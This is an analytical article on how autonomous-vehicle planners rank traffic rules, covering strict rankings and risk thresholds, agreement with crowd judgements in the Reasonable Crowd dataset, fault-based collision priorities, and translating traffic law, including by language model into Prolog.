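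1. The planner treats every rule as a hard constraint and looks for a trajectory that satisfies them all.
2. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest class. The rules in that class become soft constraints, and the planner keeps their violation as small as it can.
3. If that fails, it enforces the lowest class again and relaxes the second lowest, then relaxes both together, and so on up the ranking.
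4. It stops at the first combination that yields a trajectory and checks which of the relaxed rules the car would actually break.

There are at most eight combinations to try with three classes and up to 4,096 with a dozen, though the planner usually wouldn't need to try them all. Each small optimisation took less than 0.01 seconds, but the planner has to solve a long series of them for every combination it tries. It also still uses weights in a limited way, adding up the violations of all the relaxed rules with larger penalties for those in higher classes.

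When the car had to pass between the parked and the moving vehicle, relaxing the minimum-speed rule was enough. The car slowed down, scored 0.539 on that rule on a scale from 0 to 1, and satisfied all the others. Xiao and colleagues also use the method to grade trajectories after the fact. A trajectory they drew by hand broke only the minimum-speed rule, with a score of 0.682, but failed the grading because the planner had found a better one.

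Another of their scenarios resembles the delivery truck case. Someone has just got out of a parked vehicle in front of the car, and another pedestrian is nearby. The planner again relaxed only the minimum speed rule, and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This was correct under the ranking, because the car broke only the lowest rule. Xiao and colleagues thought stopping might not be desirable, so they relaxed lane keeping as well, and the car went round the vehicle. It scored 0.058 on lane keeping and 0.359 on minimum speed.

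The planner had met its specification, but its designers preferred another trajectory, so the fault was in how the rules were ranked. A car can get stuck behind a truck if lane keeping ranks above making progress. Censi and colleagues' example ranks the blockage rule above lane keeping, so the car gets past.

This planner needs to be told in advance where everyone will go, information a real car does not have. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the same work, also describes an online method for a car that can sense only 20 metres around it. Rules about pedestrians or parked vehicles become active when the car detects one. In a comparison on a curved road, the step that keeps the car near its intended path took about 4 milliseconds with the offline method but one to two seconds with the online one.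 At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 to 28 metres during that longer delay, roughly the range of the simulated sensors. Xiao and colleagues expected better software to cut the delay significantly.

### Turning a ranking into one number

Halder and colleagues' planner uses twelve rules written in signal temporal logic and ranked in a strict order. They intend it only for situations where an ordinary planner cannot satisfy every rule. They want a human operator or an automated check to approve the planned breach before the car carries it out, and the car to perform a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is refused.

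Planners usually apply such a ranking by minimizing the violation score on the top rule, then minimizing the score on the next rule without raising the first, and so on down the list. With twelve rules, that takes twelve searches. Halder and colleagues replace them with a single search by sorting each rule's violation scores into numbered bands, with band 0 for full compliance, and combining the band numbers into one total.

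In one example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The collision rule has bands 0 and 1, the progress rule 0 to 6 and the lane-keeping rule 0 to 3.

total = 32 × collision band + 4 × progress band + lane band

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
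| Passes but fails to return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but fails to return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keeps to its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This is a weighted sum, but it avoids the problem with the twelve metres of line because each score is capped. The worst lane score is 3, which is less than the 4 points for a single band of progress. The worst progress and lane scores together come to 27, less than the 32 points for a collision, so crossing the line can't outweigh a collision however long the truck is.

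Halder and colleagues also had to change how they measured violations. The first two trajectories in the table stray equally far over the lane boundary, so a score based only on the greatest distance is the same for the car that returns to its lane and the one that doesn't. A score based only on duration did worse in another simulation, where the car moved aside for an ambulance, left the road and never came back. They therefore combine distance and duration in one score.

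To find the trajectory with the lowest total, the planner generates 1,000 random variations in steering and acceleration, simulates each over the next three seconds, and shifts its plan towards the best ones. It repeats this for twenty rounds, with fewer variations each time. In 1,750 simulated traffic scenes, this method took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule search. The rule-by-rule search found no solution in 51.3% of the scenes, because at each stage it had to discard every trajectory that didn't match the scores it had already fixed. Where it succeeded, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

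Halder and colleagues assumed in their simulations that other road users keep their present velocity, and they have not yet tested the method on a real car. The planner tries only a limited number of variations, so it may not find the best trajectory.

A more serious weakness is that the collision rule in these tests has only two bands, "collision" and "no collision". Like any yes-or-no rule, it gives the planner no reason to brake when a collision is unavoidable. Halder and colleagues note that other bands are possible.

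### Rules in learned planners

The planners above apply the rules while searching for a trajectory, but a learned planner gets its behaviour from training data. Developers can add rules during training by rewarding the model for good simulated drives and subtracting points for breaches. Those deductions act as weights, so a penalty of 1,000 points for a collision and one point per metre of line would push the model towards the bad trade-off in the first example. After training, developers could not simply look up that trade-off in the model or correct it by changing one number. Halder and colleagues observe that methods that learn to satisfy temporal-logic rules run fast but typically lack formal guarantees.

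Developers can also apply rules after the model has proposed its trajectories. In Le Large and colleagues' planner, the two-second collision check is a hard constraint, while progress and comfort are weighted against each other. A developer could replace the planner's scoring formula with a rulebook and later change the ranking of its rules without retraining the model. However, the rulebook could choose only among the trajectories the model proposed.

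Censi and colleagues suggest learning the required clearance from local driving data, along with some of the less important rules and priorities. They argue that this can never compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the rules that protect safety stay at the top. That argument works only if those top rules do not depend on anything learned. In the four-trajectory example, the clearance rule is the only one about distance from the obstacle. If the car learned from bad data that ten centimetres was enough, no higher rule would stop it from passing that close.

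### When a tiny difference decides

A strict ranking prevents the car from endangering a person to avoid crossing a painted line, but it also rules out even a slightly riskier option, however much progress that option would allow. Suppose the top rule is to minimize the probability of hitting a pedestrian. Waiting behind the truck carries a risk of 1.0 in a million, because somebody might walk into the car's path as it stops. Passing with plenty of room carries a risk of 1.1 in a million, so the planner has to wait. When it compares the options again a moment later, moving off will probably still be slightly riskier than standing still, so the car may never move.

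Halder and colleagues illustrate the problem with an abstract example. A trajectory that scores 3.005 and 100 on two ranked rules beats one that scores 3.006 and 2, because the 0.001 difference on the higher-ranked rule decides the outcome despite the far larger difference on the other.

Xiao and colleagues had a similar problem when they graded a hand-drawn trajectory in the scenario with the person getting out of a parked vehicle. Its violation scores were 0.01 for clearance from moving vehicles and 0.025 for lane keeping. The planner found an alternative that kept full clearance but scored 0.028 for lane keeping and 0.742 for minimum speed. The hand-drawn trajectory failed because of that 0.01, although the alternative was much slower. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their test would reject a trajectory even if the alternative were only slightly better, and they suggest adding a "provisional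 pass" for such cases.

Rules about distance usually avoid this problem. If the required gap is 1.5 metres, every trajectory that leaves at least that much scores zero, so many tie and the planner can choose between them by progress. Whoever chose 1.5 metres has already decided which risks to ignore. With probabilities, the planner can rarely use progress to choose, because two trajectories almost never have exactly the same risk and the risk is almost never zero.

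A car that ranks safety strictly above progress is more likely to get stuck in a crowd. When people leaving a stadium walk around the car, any forward movement is more likely to touch someone than standing still is. A human driver would creep forward and expect people to make way. A planner that assumes everyone will keep their current speed and direction doesn't account for this, so it overestimates the risk of creeping. Even with an accurate forecast, a strict ranking would keep the car still unless creeping was at least as safe as waiting.

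If someone deliberately stands in front of the car, the ranking is right to keep the car where it is, because driving at them would be dangerous by any standard. But anyone who knows how the ranking works can block the car for as long as they like. The solution is to give the car other options, such as reversing or asking for remote assistance, rather than to rank progress above the person's safety. If the person blocking the car is threatening the passenger, waiting is dangerous too, and a rule that protects only people outside the car would ignore that danger.

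### Ignoring small risks

The obvious fix for the car that never moves is to treat every risk below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of 2 in a million for each pass, waiting and passing both score zero on the pedestrian rule, so the car passes, because passing makes more progress. It could also creep through a crowd if the risk stayed low enough. It would still wait for someone who deliberately blocks it, as it should.

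Somebody now has to choose the threshold, and a risk that looks negligible for one car can add up across a fleet. If 3,000 cars each pass 100 such obstructions a day, they make 300,000 passes daily, and the extra risk of 0.1 in a million adds about 11 collisions a year. If every pass carried a risk just under the threshold, the fleet would hit about 220 people a year. The unit also matters, because a limit of 2 in a million for each pass is very different from the same limit for each of the ten commands the car issues every second.

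Below the threshold, the planner also ignores differences in risk. Risks of 0.1 and 1.9 in a million both count as zero, so it would accept nineteen times the risk to save a second. A designer can add a lower-ranked rule that weighs the remaining risk against progress, but must then decide again how much risk is acceptable for a given time saving. Above the threshold, the original problem remains, because the planner still chooses a risk of 3.0 in a million over 3.1, however much progress the riskier option offers.

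It is tempting to deal with this by treating any two risks that are nearly equal as a tie. Suppose differences of up to 0.15 in a million don't count, and the car has these options:

| Option | Risk per million | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.0 | None |
| Creep forward | 1.1 | Some |
| Pass | 1.2 | Most |

Creeping beats waiting because their risks count as tied and creeping makes more progress. Passing beats creeping for the same reason. But waiting beats passing, because the 0.2 difference in their risks is too large to ignore. So whichever option the planner chooses, another one beats it.

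If the planner compares options in pairs and keeps the winner each time, its choice depends on which pair it compares first. It passes if it first compares waiting with creeping, creeps if it first compares waiting with passing, and waits if it first compares creeping with passing. Censi and colleagues prove that their ordering of trajectories has no such cycles, but their proof relies on exact comparisons, which this planner does not make.

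The planner could instead find the lowest available risk, keep every option within 0.15 of it, and pick the one that makes the most progress. Here it would creep forward. But suppose waiting becomes impossible, perhaps because an ambulance needs the space. The lowest available risk is then 1.1, which brings passing within the margin, so the car passes. It accepts a higher risk because it lost an option it wasn't going to choose.

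Halder and colleagues' bands avoid circular preferences because each trajectory's band number does not depend on the other trajectories. The researchers argue that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h may be equivalent in practice, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is clearly worse, and bands can capture that. But two almost identical trajectories count as different if they fall on opposite sides of a band's edge. In tests on 10,000 simplified problems, narrower bands gave results closer to those of the exact ranking. That helps only if the exact ranking is right, and narrow enough bands would again separate 1.0 from 1.1 in a million.

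The choice at the truck would then depend on where the designer put the edges. If an edge is at 1.05 in a million, only waiting falls in the lowest band, so the car waits. If the edge is at 1.15, waiting and creeping tie on risk, and the car creeps forward. If there is no edge between 1.0 and 1.2, all three options tie and the car passes.

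## Checking a ranking of rules against human judgement

Slightly moving the edge of a risk band can change whether the car waits behind the delivery truck or passes it. The right choice can't be calculated, because it depends on what people want from the car. One way to check a ranking of rules against those preferences is to show people two ways of driving through the same scene, ask which is better, and count how often their answers match the ranking.

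### The Reasonable Crowd

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Motional, built a public dataset of such comparisons for *The Reasonable Crowd*. They created 92 simulated traffic scenarios with 576 trajectories through them, and showed pairs of videos to 65 people hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. Participants picked the video in each pair that showed the more reasonable driving, casting 40,560 votes on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

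Helou and colleagues then used a statistical model to turn the votes into a single score for each trajectory. In each pair, the trajectory with the higher score counts as the crowd's choice. A ranking's agreement with the crowd is the percentage of pairs in which it puts the crowd's choice first.

The scenes cover only a small part of driving. The weather is always sunny, and there are no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Other road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car. The videos do not always show clearly whether a collision happened, and viewers find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation.

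Participants judged which driving was more reasonable, which may not be the driving they considered safer. For example, someone might think that waiting behind the truck is safer but that passing it is more reasonable. The ScenicRules documentation page *Evaluation against Human Preferences* blurs this distinction by describing the votes as choices of which trajectory is "safer or more 'reasonable'".

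### How often rankings match the crowd

Chang and colleagues tested a ranking they had written without fitting it to these votes. They ranked the rules in groups. Rules that directly affect people's safety come first, followed by rules about keeping to the road and the correct side of it. Below those are rules that make traffic safer and smoother, then rules that make the car predictable to others, and then precautions against possible future risks.

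This ranking matched the crowd's choice in 80.9% of pairs. The best model that Helou and colleagues trained on the votes, a random forest, reached 82.3%. A random forest takes the majority answer from many decision trees, each of which sorts the pairs by a series of yes-or-no questions about their violation scores. Logistic regression, which here amounts to a weighted sum with weights learned from the votes, reached 79.1%. They tested both models on scenarios left out of the training.

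The published margins on these figures are about two points either way, so the order of the three methods is uncertain. Still, a ranking that people can read and argue about did roughly as well as models fitted to the answers.

However, the ranking was not entirely independent of the dataset. Chang and colleagues collected their rules from earlier papers, including one by Helou and colleagues that had already reported where the crowd disagreed with an older set of rules. The two papers also share an author, Wongpiromsarn. These links are a much weaker form of dependence than training on the votes, but a team that had never seen the earlier results would have provided a cleaner test.

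Chang and colleagues left the rules about progress and passenger comfort out of the comparison because of limitations in the dataset. They argue that including them would not have lowered the score, since those rules rank last. That is plausible, because a rule at the bottom can decide only the pairs that tie on every rule above it. But it also means that the 80.9% is no evidence that progress belongs at the bottom. Even a ranking that matched the crowd on all 1,682 pairs could leave the car stuck at the delivery truck. Their default ranking would keep the car waiting for as long as the truck stayed there, because keeping to the correct side of the road outranks progress.

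### What the 84% figure excuses

The median participant matched the crowd's choice 84.1% of the time. Chang and colleagues use this figure to argue that much of their ranking's 19% disagreement with the crowd comes from natural variation in human judgement, and they consider a perfect match inherently unlikely.

A ranking that captured what the participants have in common could score far above the typical participant's 84%, so a ranking at 81% may still be well short of the maximum. Half of the participants scored at least 84% themselves, and the crowd's choice pools many votes, which cancels out much of the variation between individuals. If each of 24 people independently had an 84% chance of picking the same trajectory, a majority would pick it more than 99.9% of the time.

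Errors are excusable on pairs where the crowd was split. Helou and colleagues report their models' results at different levels of consensus. The rulebook in the table below is their own, written by experts who had not seen the votes. It left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because it did not rank crowding a vehicle on the left against crowding one on the right. A small decision tree trained on the votes ranked those pairs.

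| Share of votes for the more popular trajectory | Pairs | Rulebook's agreement | Random forest's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% | 93.3% |

If the 180 closest pairs were coin tosses, even an excellent ranking would get about 90 of them wrong, which is 5% of the whole dataset. Treating the next 146 as coin tosses too would bring the total to about 10%, roughly half of the disagreement that Chang and colleagues found.

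The errors in the bottom row are harder to excuse, because at least nine in ten people agreed on those pairs and the rulebook still picked the other trajectory 13% of the time. These errors cover about 100 pairs, roughly a quarter of all the rulebook's errors. Chang and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for their newer ranking, so it may do better on these pairs.

Overall agreement also weights all errors equally. In one pair, the car hits a pedestrian in one video and a vehicle in the other, and 29 of 34 people preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that video as better, because its top priority is avoiding collisions with vulnerable road users. The random forest and the logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. The random forest had the higher overall agreement, but a designer would have good reason to reject it for that error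 alone.

### What the votes revealed about particular rules

The disagreements helped identify faults in individual rules. In one scenario, the car could change lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian beside the road, or stay in its lane and come closer than the rule allowed. All 14 people who compared the two options preferred staying in the lane. Helou and colleagues concluded that the required distance might be too large.

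In another pair, the car passed slowly and close to a pedestrian on the road in one case, and much faster but further away in the other. The clearance rule scored the slow pass as worse, although the rule already required more distance at higher speeds. Of 34 people, 33 preferred the slow pass, which suggests that the required distance should increase more steeply with speed.

A third pair of trajectories tested strict ranking. The first strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and the second came much too close to a vehicle on the right. The rulebook ranked keeping to the correct side above clearance from vehicles, so it rejected the first trajectory, but everyone who voted preferred that one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule when it falls below a threshold learned from data. This would leave the difficult choice of threshold to whoever collects the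 data.

Chang and colleagues tried changing the definitions of some rules while keeping the ranking the same. They counted how often the preferred trajectory changed, and how often a different rule decided the comparison:

| Change in definition | Preferences changed | Deciding rule changed | Agreement with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.97% |
| Correct side of the road: test the car's centre instead of its whole outline | 69 | 171 | 78.95% |
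| Vehicle clearance: sort vehicles into front, left and right by where the car points instead of by its future path | 23 | 251 | 81.63% |
| Vehicle clearance: add up all shortfalls instead of taking the largest | 6 | 1 | 80.92% |

The first change, testing the car's centre instead of its whole outline, matters in the delivery truck case. A car two metres wide can have almost a metre of its width in the oncoming lane before its centre crosses the line. That car breaks the rule if the whole outline is tested, but not if only the centre is. Testing the centre reduced agreement with human judgement by a net 34 pairs, so the whole outline appears to be closer to what people have in mind.

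The second change mostly affected which rule explained a choice. On a left-hand bend, a vehicle further along the same lane is in front of the car if position is judged along the path, but to its left if judged by the direction the car is pointing. The software may choose the same trajectory under either definition but report a different rule as the reason. The deciding rule changed in about 15% of all comparisons, far more often than the preference did. Engineers value rulebooks partly because they can point to the rule that decided a choice, but a company explaining a crash to an investigator could give a different reason depending on a definition that hardly affected the driving.

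The last change made almost no difference to these comparisons, even though the two ways of scoring can disagree sharply in invented examples. Testing on many scenes is the only way to tell which details of wording matter.

### Rankings fitted to each scene

One disagreement concerned the scene, described earlier, in which several pedestrians walked up close to the car. Under Chang and colleagues' default ranking, swerving was the better choice because restoring the car's distance from the pedestrians ranked above driving predictably, but most people wanted the car to hold its course.

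Swapping the two groups of rules gives the voters' answer in this scene. But the swapped ranking would be a poor choice in a scene where the car itself had closed the gap, because it ranks predictable driving above moving away from the people the car is crowding. The voters cared about who had caused the problem, and neither order of the groups takes that into account.

Chang and colleagues then fitted a separate ranking to each of the 92 scenarios. They kept the safety-critical group on top and searched for the best order of the other four. Agreement rose to 85.08% when they allowed swaps only between neighbouring groups, and to 85.97% when they allowed any swap. Trying every possible order did not raise it further. They conclude that people's preferences depend on the context.

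The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the search for scenario-specific rankings appears to have used the same votes for fitting and scoring. Chang and colleagues do not describe dividing the data for this search. They did divide it when they tuned the rules' thresholds separately, using the same five-way division as Helou and colleagues, and that tuning raised agreement from 80.9% to 81.8%.

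Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and each scenario has only 18 pairs on average. The default order is one of the 24, so the best order cannot score worse than the default on the votes used to choose it. Some improvement is therefore likely even if context makes no difference. The gain of five points is about 84 pairs, or fewer than one per scenario on average. A better test would choose the order using some of a scenario's pairs and check it on the rest.

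A car on the road also has no human votes about the scene in front of it. To use scene-specific rankings, it would have to match that scene to a similar known one, and a wrong match would give it the wrong priorities.

### Ranking by fault

If people care about who caused a near miss, it seems natural to apply the same idea to collisions. Censi and colleagues do this by ranking the avoidance of collisions that are the car's fault above the avoidance of collisions that others cause. In their experiment with a vehicle in each lane, this ranking made the car hit the wrong-way vehicle in its own lane rather than swerve into a slower collision.

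Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford who has worked on the problem with Ford, defends a similar outcome in the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). If a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane, he sees no justification for swerving into another car whose driver was obeying the law, because that driver had no part in the problem and was entitled to expect a safe journey. Gerdes also doubts that any system could work out which collision would do less harm, because nobody can know how the people involved will react or what a particular impact will do.

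He thinks that despite the cyclist's mistake, the car must still do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist, short of involving someone else. A ranking by fault can include this obligation, because the lower-ranked rule still requires the car to brake for people who are in the wrong.

The trolley problem complicates the case for holding course. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think diverting it is permissible, even though the one person had no part in the danger. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments that such cases are irrelevant to self-driving cars. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that self-driving cars should not swerve in such dilemmas, and asks how someone who accepts diverting the trolley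 can justify not swerving when the two cases look so similar. One possible answer is Gerdes's point about uncertainty, since the trolley problem specifies who will die, whereas in a real crash this is uncertain.

If a strict ranking puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that somebody else causes, the slightest collision of the first kind counts as worse than the most severe of the second. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the car can either brake in its lane and hit the child or swerve and scrape an empty parked car. If the software assigns blame to the child for the first collision and to the car for the second, a ranking with only these two rules makes the car hit the child.

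Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their illustrative full ranking, and a rule about harm to people would protect the child. But if that rule ranks above fault, it also determines what the car does in the two-vehicle case. Assuming both vehicles have people inside, the slower impact does less harm, so the car swerves into the vehicle that was in its proper lane. Fault would matter only when the expected harm was exactly equal.

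Helou and colleagues' rulebook avoids this by ranking collisions with pedestrians and cyclists above collisions with vehicles. A designer could add a rule about fault that applied only between vehicles, and the child would still be safe. But the car would swerve into an oncoming vehicle to avoid Gerdes's cyclist, which is what Gerdes objects to. To satisfy him and protect the child, the rules would have to distinguish an empty parked car from an occupied one, and the car would have to tell them apart in a fraction of a second.

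Fault is also a convenient standard for manufacturers, who may have to pay for collisions their cars cause. A company that writes its own definition of fault and ranks avoiding fault first could reduce its legal bills without reducing injuries.

### Who should set the priorities

Censi and colleagues argue that governments should set the rules and priorities for safety and liability in national and global regulations, after an informed public debate, and that "it should not be up to engineers to choose these important aspects". Manufacturers could then choose the remaining priorities. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, by De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, similarly treats driving behaviour as a matter for regulators and society as well as engineers.

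A dataset such as the Reasonable Crowd could inform that debate but not replace it. Its 65 participants were experienced North American drivers, and people who mostly walk or cycle might disagree with them about how much room a car should leave. The participants also voted on particular videos, so a preference for one swerve over another doesn't show that they endorse a general principle about fault.

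The rewording results show that, to get consistent behaviour, a regulator would have to define terms such as "the correct side of the road" and set the thresholds, as well as rank the rules. If two manufacturers adopted the same national ranking but one tested the car's outline and the other its centre, their cars would sometimes choose different trajectories.

Gerdes thinks society has already made the main decisions. In his view, traffic law, court rulings and jury instructions describe a duty of care that every driver owes to other road users. This duty requires drivers to follow traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision. He rejects the idea that an automated car may speed because human drivers do, so on his account a crowd's approval would not justify an illegal manoeuvre. He also argues that people would have more reason to trust a car that kept to these duties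 than one that weighed their lives against others'.

This has the advantage of relying on institutions that already deal with crashes. But the duty of care uses words such as "reasonable", and a planner needs numbers. Gerdes, in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, says that a simple model can translate reasonableness into engineering terms while leaving developers some freedom. That freedom can cover serious matters, such as how fast to drive near a school. The duty to drive at a prudent speed applied outside the school in Santa Monica, yet people still disagree about whether 17 mph was prudent.

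Gerdes's exception is also narrow. It would not allow a car to exceed the speed limit briefly when no collision is imminent, even if doing so might reduce risk. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) considers a broader exception, which would let cars break traffic rules to minimise risk, and examines speeding and mounting the pavement as examples.

Under that principle, the car should wait behind the delivery truck, because it can avoid a collision by staying where it is, without crossing the solid line. It may cross only if traffic law lets drivers cross the line to pass an obstruction.

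## Exceptions in traffic law

Traffic law often lets drivers cross the centre line. Western Australia's Road Safety Commission says drivers there may cross a continuous centre line to avoid an obstruction if they have a clear view of approaching traffic and it is safe. Under that rule, the car behind the delivery truck could legally pass.

Drivers have to disregard markings, signs and lights in other cases too. In 2017, Henry Prakken, who studies how computers can reason about law, examined what Dutch traffic law would require of a self-driving car. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites his study to explain why legal compliance is hard to build into a car. Under Dutch law's explicit order of priority, a police officer's instructions override signs and rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and traffic lights override signs about who gives way. If an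 officer orders a car to stop in a junction, the driver must stop there, although the law otherwise forbids blocking junctions.

Emergency vehicles also change what the law requires. Other drivers have to make way for them, and their own drivers are exempt from some rules. In Britain, for example, an ambulance on duty may stop beside a solid white line where an ordinary car may not.

### Three translations of one statute

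The British rule on crossing a solid line is in paragraph 9 of *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*, part of a set of regulations from 2016. It applies where the road has a double line down the middle and the line nearer the driver is solid. Since Britain drives on the left, drivers have to keep that solid line on their right. The driver may cross or straddle the line "if it is safe to do so and if necessary to do so" for one of these purposes:

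- (a) entering a side road or neighbouring premises
- (b) passing "a stationary vehicle"
- (c) "circumstances outside the control of the driver"
- (d) avoiding an accident
- (e) passing a road maintenance vehicle that is working at up to 10 mph and displays the required sign
- (f) passing a bicycle moving at up to 10 mph
- (g) passing a horse that someone is riding or leading at up to 10 mph
- (h) obeying a uniformed constable or traffic officer, or a traffic warden

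The simplest translation keeps only the prohibition. In the temporal logic used for the pedestrian rule, where G means "at every moment", the formula is:

G ( solid line on the car's side → car stays on its own side )

The arrow means "if … then". This formula keeps the car waiting behind the delivery truck, even though exception (b) lets a driver pass. It would also stop the car from turning across the line into its passenger's driveway.

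Adding the exceptions gives a second formula:

G ( car crosses the line → safe ∧ necessary ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e ∨ f ∨ g ∨ h) )

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and each letter is a predicate for one of the eight purposes. The car may now pass the truck. But suppose a police officer beside the truck raises her palm to hold the car back. The formula still lets the car cross, because the truck is stationary, the oncoming lane is empty and there is no other way past. A list of exceptions can only add permissions, so it cannot represent the officer's signal, which takes one away. An engineer could add "and no officer forbids it", but temporary signs and every later change in the law would also need clauses.

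Lawyers usually treat an exception as a separate rule. The general rule holds by default, and a more specific or higher-ranking rule can defeat it. Logicians call such rules defeasible. The third translation uses three of them:

1. If there is a solid line on the car's side, the car must not cross it.
2. If a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and crossing is safe and necessary, the car may cross.
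3. If a police officer gives an instruction, the car must follow it.

Rule 2 overrides rule 1 because it is more specific. Rule 3 overrides both because the law gives an officer's instructions priority. The car now waits when the officer raises her palm.

This resembles a rulebook, but a rulebook gives a car a violation score for lane keeping when it crosses the line to keep clear of a person, even though crossing was the right choice. When rule 2 defeats rule 1, the car has no duty to stay behind the line, so its score should be zero. A planner that counts lawful crossings as breaches will cross too rarely, and its records will overstate how often the car breaks the law. Manas and colleagues describe a system that adds layers of exceptions to a base rule and logs whether one of them justified the manoeuvre.

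Prakken found that defeasible rules suit Dutch traffic law well. The law's priority articles settle many conflicts between rules, and most of the rest are settled by two general principles, that a specific rule overrides a general one and that a statute overrides a lower regulation. Occasionally a court has to decide, as in 2002, when the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the duty to give way during special manoeuvres, such as reversing or pulling out, overrides all the other priority rules. Prakken suggests writing the rules with their priorities, as the law does, and having software convert them into explicit lists of exceptions. Engineers can then change one rule when the law changes, and the software determines which lists to update.

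The third translation still fails if the officer waves the car across the line without noticing a cyclist in the oncoming lane. Rule 3 overrides every other rule, so the car must go. The British paragraph avoids this mistake because even a constable's direction excuses crossing only if it is safe. Dutch law has a general ban on causing danger, which overrides the detailed traffic rules. A designer could add a fourth rule against causing danger and rank it first, but the car would then need a way to tell what counts as danger, because ranking the rules does not determine when each one applies.

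### "Safe", "necessary" and "reasonable"

Whether the car needs to cross the line to pass the delivery truck depends on how long it should wait. Crossing probably isn't necessary if the driver is already climbing back into the cab, but it probably is if he has gone to lunch. When the car joins a queue at a red light, it also can't pass the stationary vehicles ahead without crossing the line. If "necessary" means "there is no other way past", the car may overtake the whole queue, which few people would think the exception was for.

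Drafters use such words on purpose because they can't foresee every situation. A court can decide what the words mean later, after hearing evidence and argument from both sides, but a self-driving car has to decide before it acts, with nobody to argue the other side.

A driver might straddle the line to let an ambulance through from behind. Letting an ambulance pass is not among the eight purposes, so the driver would probably have to rely on exception (c) and argue that the circumstances were outside their control. With a driverless car, it is unclear whose control counts, and whether a fault in the company's own software would be outside it. Dutch courts are strict about a similar excuse in compensation law, where a technical defect in a vehicle does not relieve its owner of liability.

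Designers can replace a vague word with a number. Dutch drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. With the same illustrative 0.2-second delay as before, a car at 50 km/h needs about 17 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s² and about 35 metres if it brakes at 3 m/s². Between those distances, the car's duty depends on how hard a driver can reasonably be expected to brake. If a designer picks 3 m/s², anyone can check the rule, but it will sometimes be wrong, for instance on ice or with a lorry close behind.

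The source of the number also matters. One group in Manas and colleagues' survey allowed a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match how police enforce them, so a car could drive at 52.5 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, even though that exceeds the legal limit.

A developer can instead leave the judgement to a learned model. A model trained on skilled drivers could account for the ice and the lorry without anyone listing them. But it may also learn to speed, and nobody could look up which braking it treats as reasonable. Training on court decisions would avoid copying drivers' bad habits, but Prakken thinks Dutch case law is too sparse and inconsistent to train on. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system in which a language model processes the relevant law and gives the planner guidance based on it. They warn that such models can invent rules or misinterpret exceptions.

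Finally, the car can refer the question to a person. At the truck, a remote assistant could see that the driver has gone to lunch and decide that crossing is necessary, and the few seconds' delay would do no harm. At the yellow light, the car would be through the junction before anyone answered. So a designer might use a fixed number or a learned model for yellow lights and a person for obstructions. The company would still have to define "necessary" for its assistants, or their answers would differ.

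Prakken points out that a car can obey a vague rule without knowing the rule's full meaning, as long as its policy keeps it within the law. For example, if a car brakes for every yellow light it can stop for without skidding, it doesn't need to know exactly when stopping becomes unreasonable. But too much caution can also break the law. In 2015, California police stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car at 25 mph for safety. State law forbids driving slowly enough to block traffic unless the low speed is "necessary for safe operation", which is also a vague term.

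### Translating traffic law by machine

Writing these translations by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., September 2026) tested whether a language model could turn traffic rules into working code without human help. It used twenty rules that German courts had derived from the sign for a solid white line. These rules differ from the British ones in ways that matter for a car crossing borders. A German driver may not cross the line to turn into a driveway or to pass a vehicle that has stopped to turn left.

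The code was in Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. The model worked through four stages in response to a single prompt:

1. It identified who acts, what they do, under what conditions, and whether the rule forbids, requires or permits it. It also listed any exceptions and unstated assumptions.
2. It described the scene in ordinary language and filled in what the rule takes for granted, such as the direction of traffic in each lane.
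3. It converted the result into Prolog and explained the connection to the original rule.
4. It set everything out in a fixed format.

The resulting code for a rule against overtaking in the oncoming lane prohibits overtaking when seven conditions hold. These include both vehicles being in the same lane, the next lane carrying oncoming traffic, and the line between the lanes being solid and white.

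Zin and colleagues compared this with two simpler prompts, each with nineteen worked examples. They checked the results by hand and counted a translation as correct only if the code ran and was faithful to the original rule.

| Method | Correct, out of 20 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, from ordinary English | 15 | 25% |
| Worked examples, from ordinary English | 12 | 40% |
| Worked examples, from simplified English | 11 | 45% |

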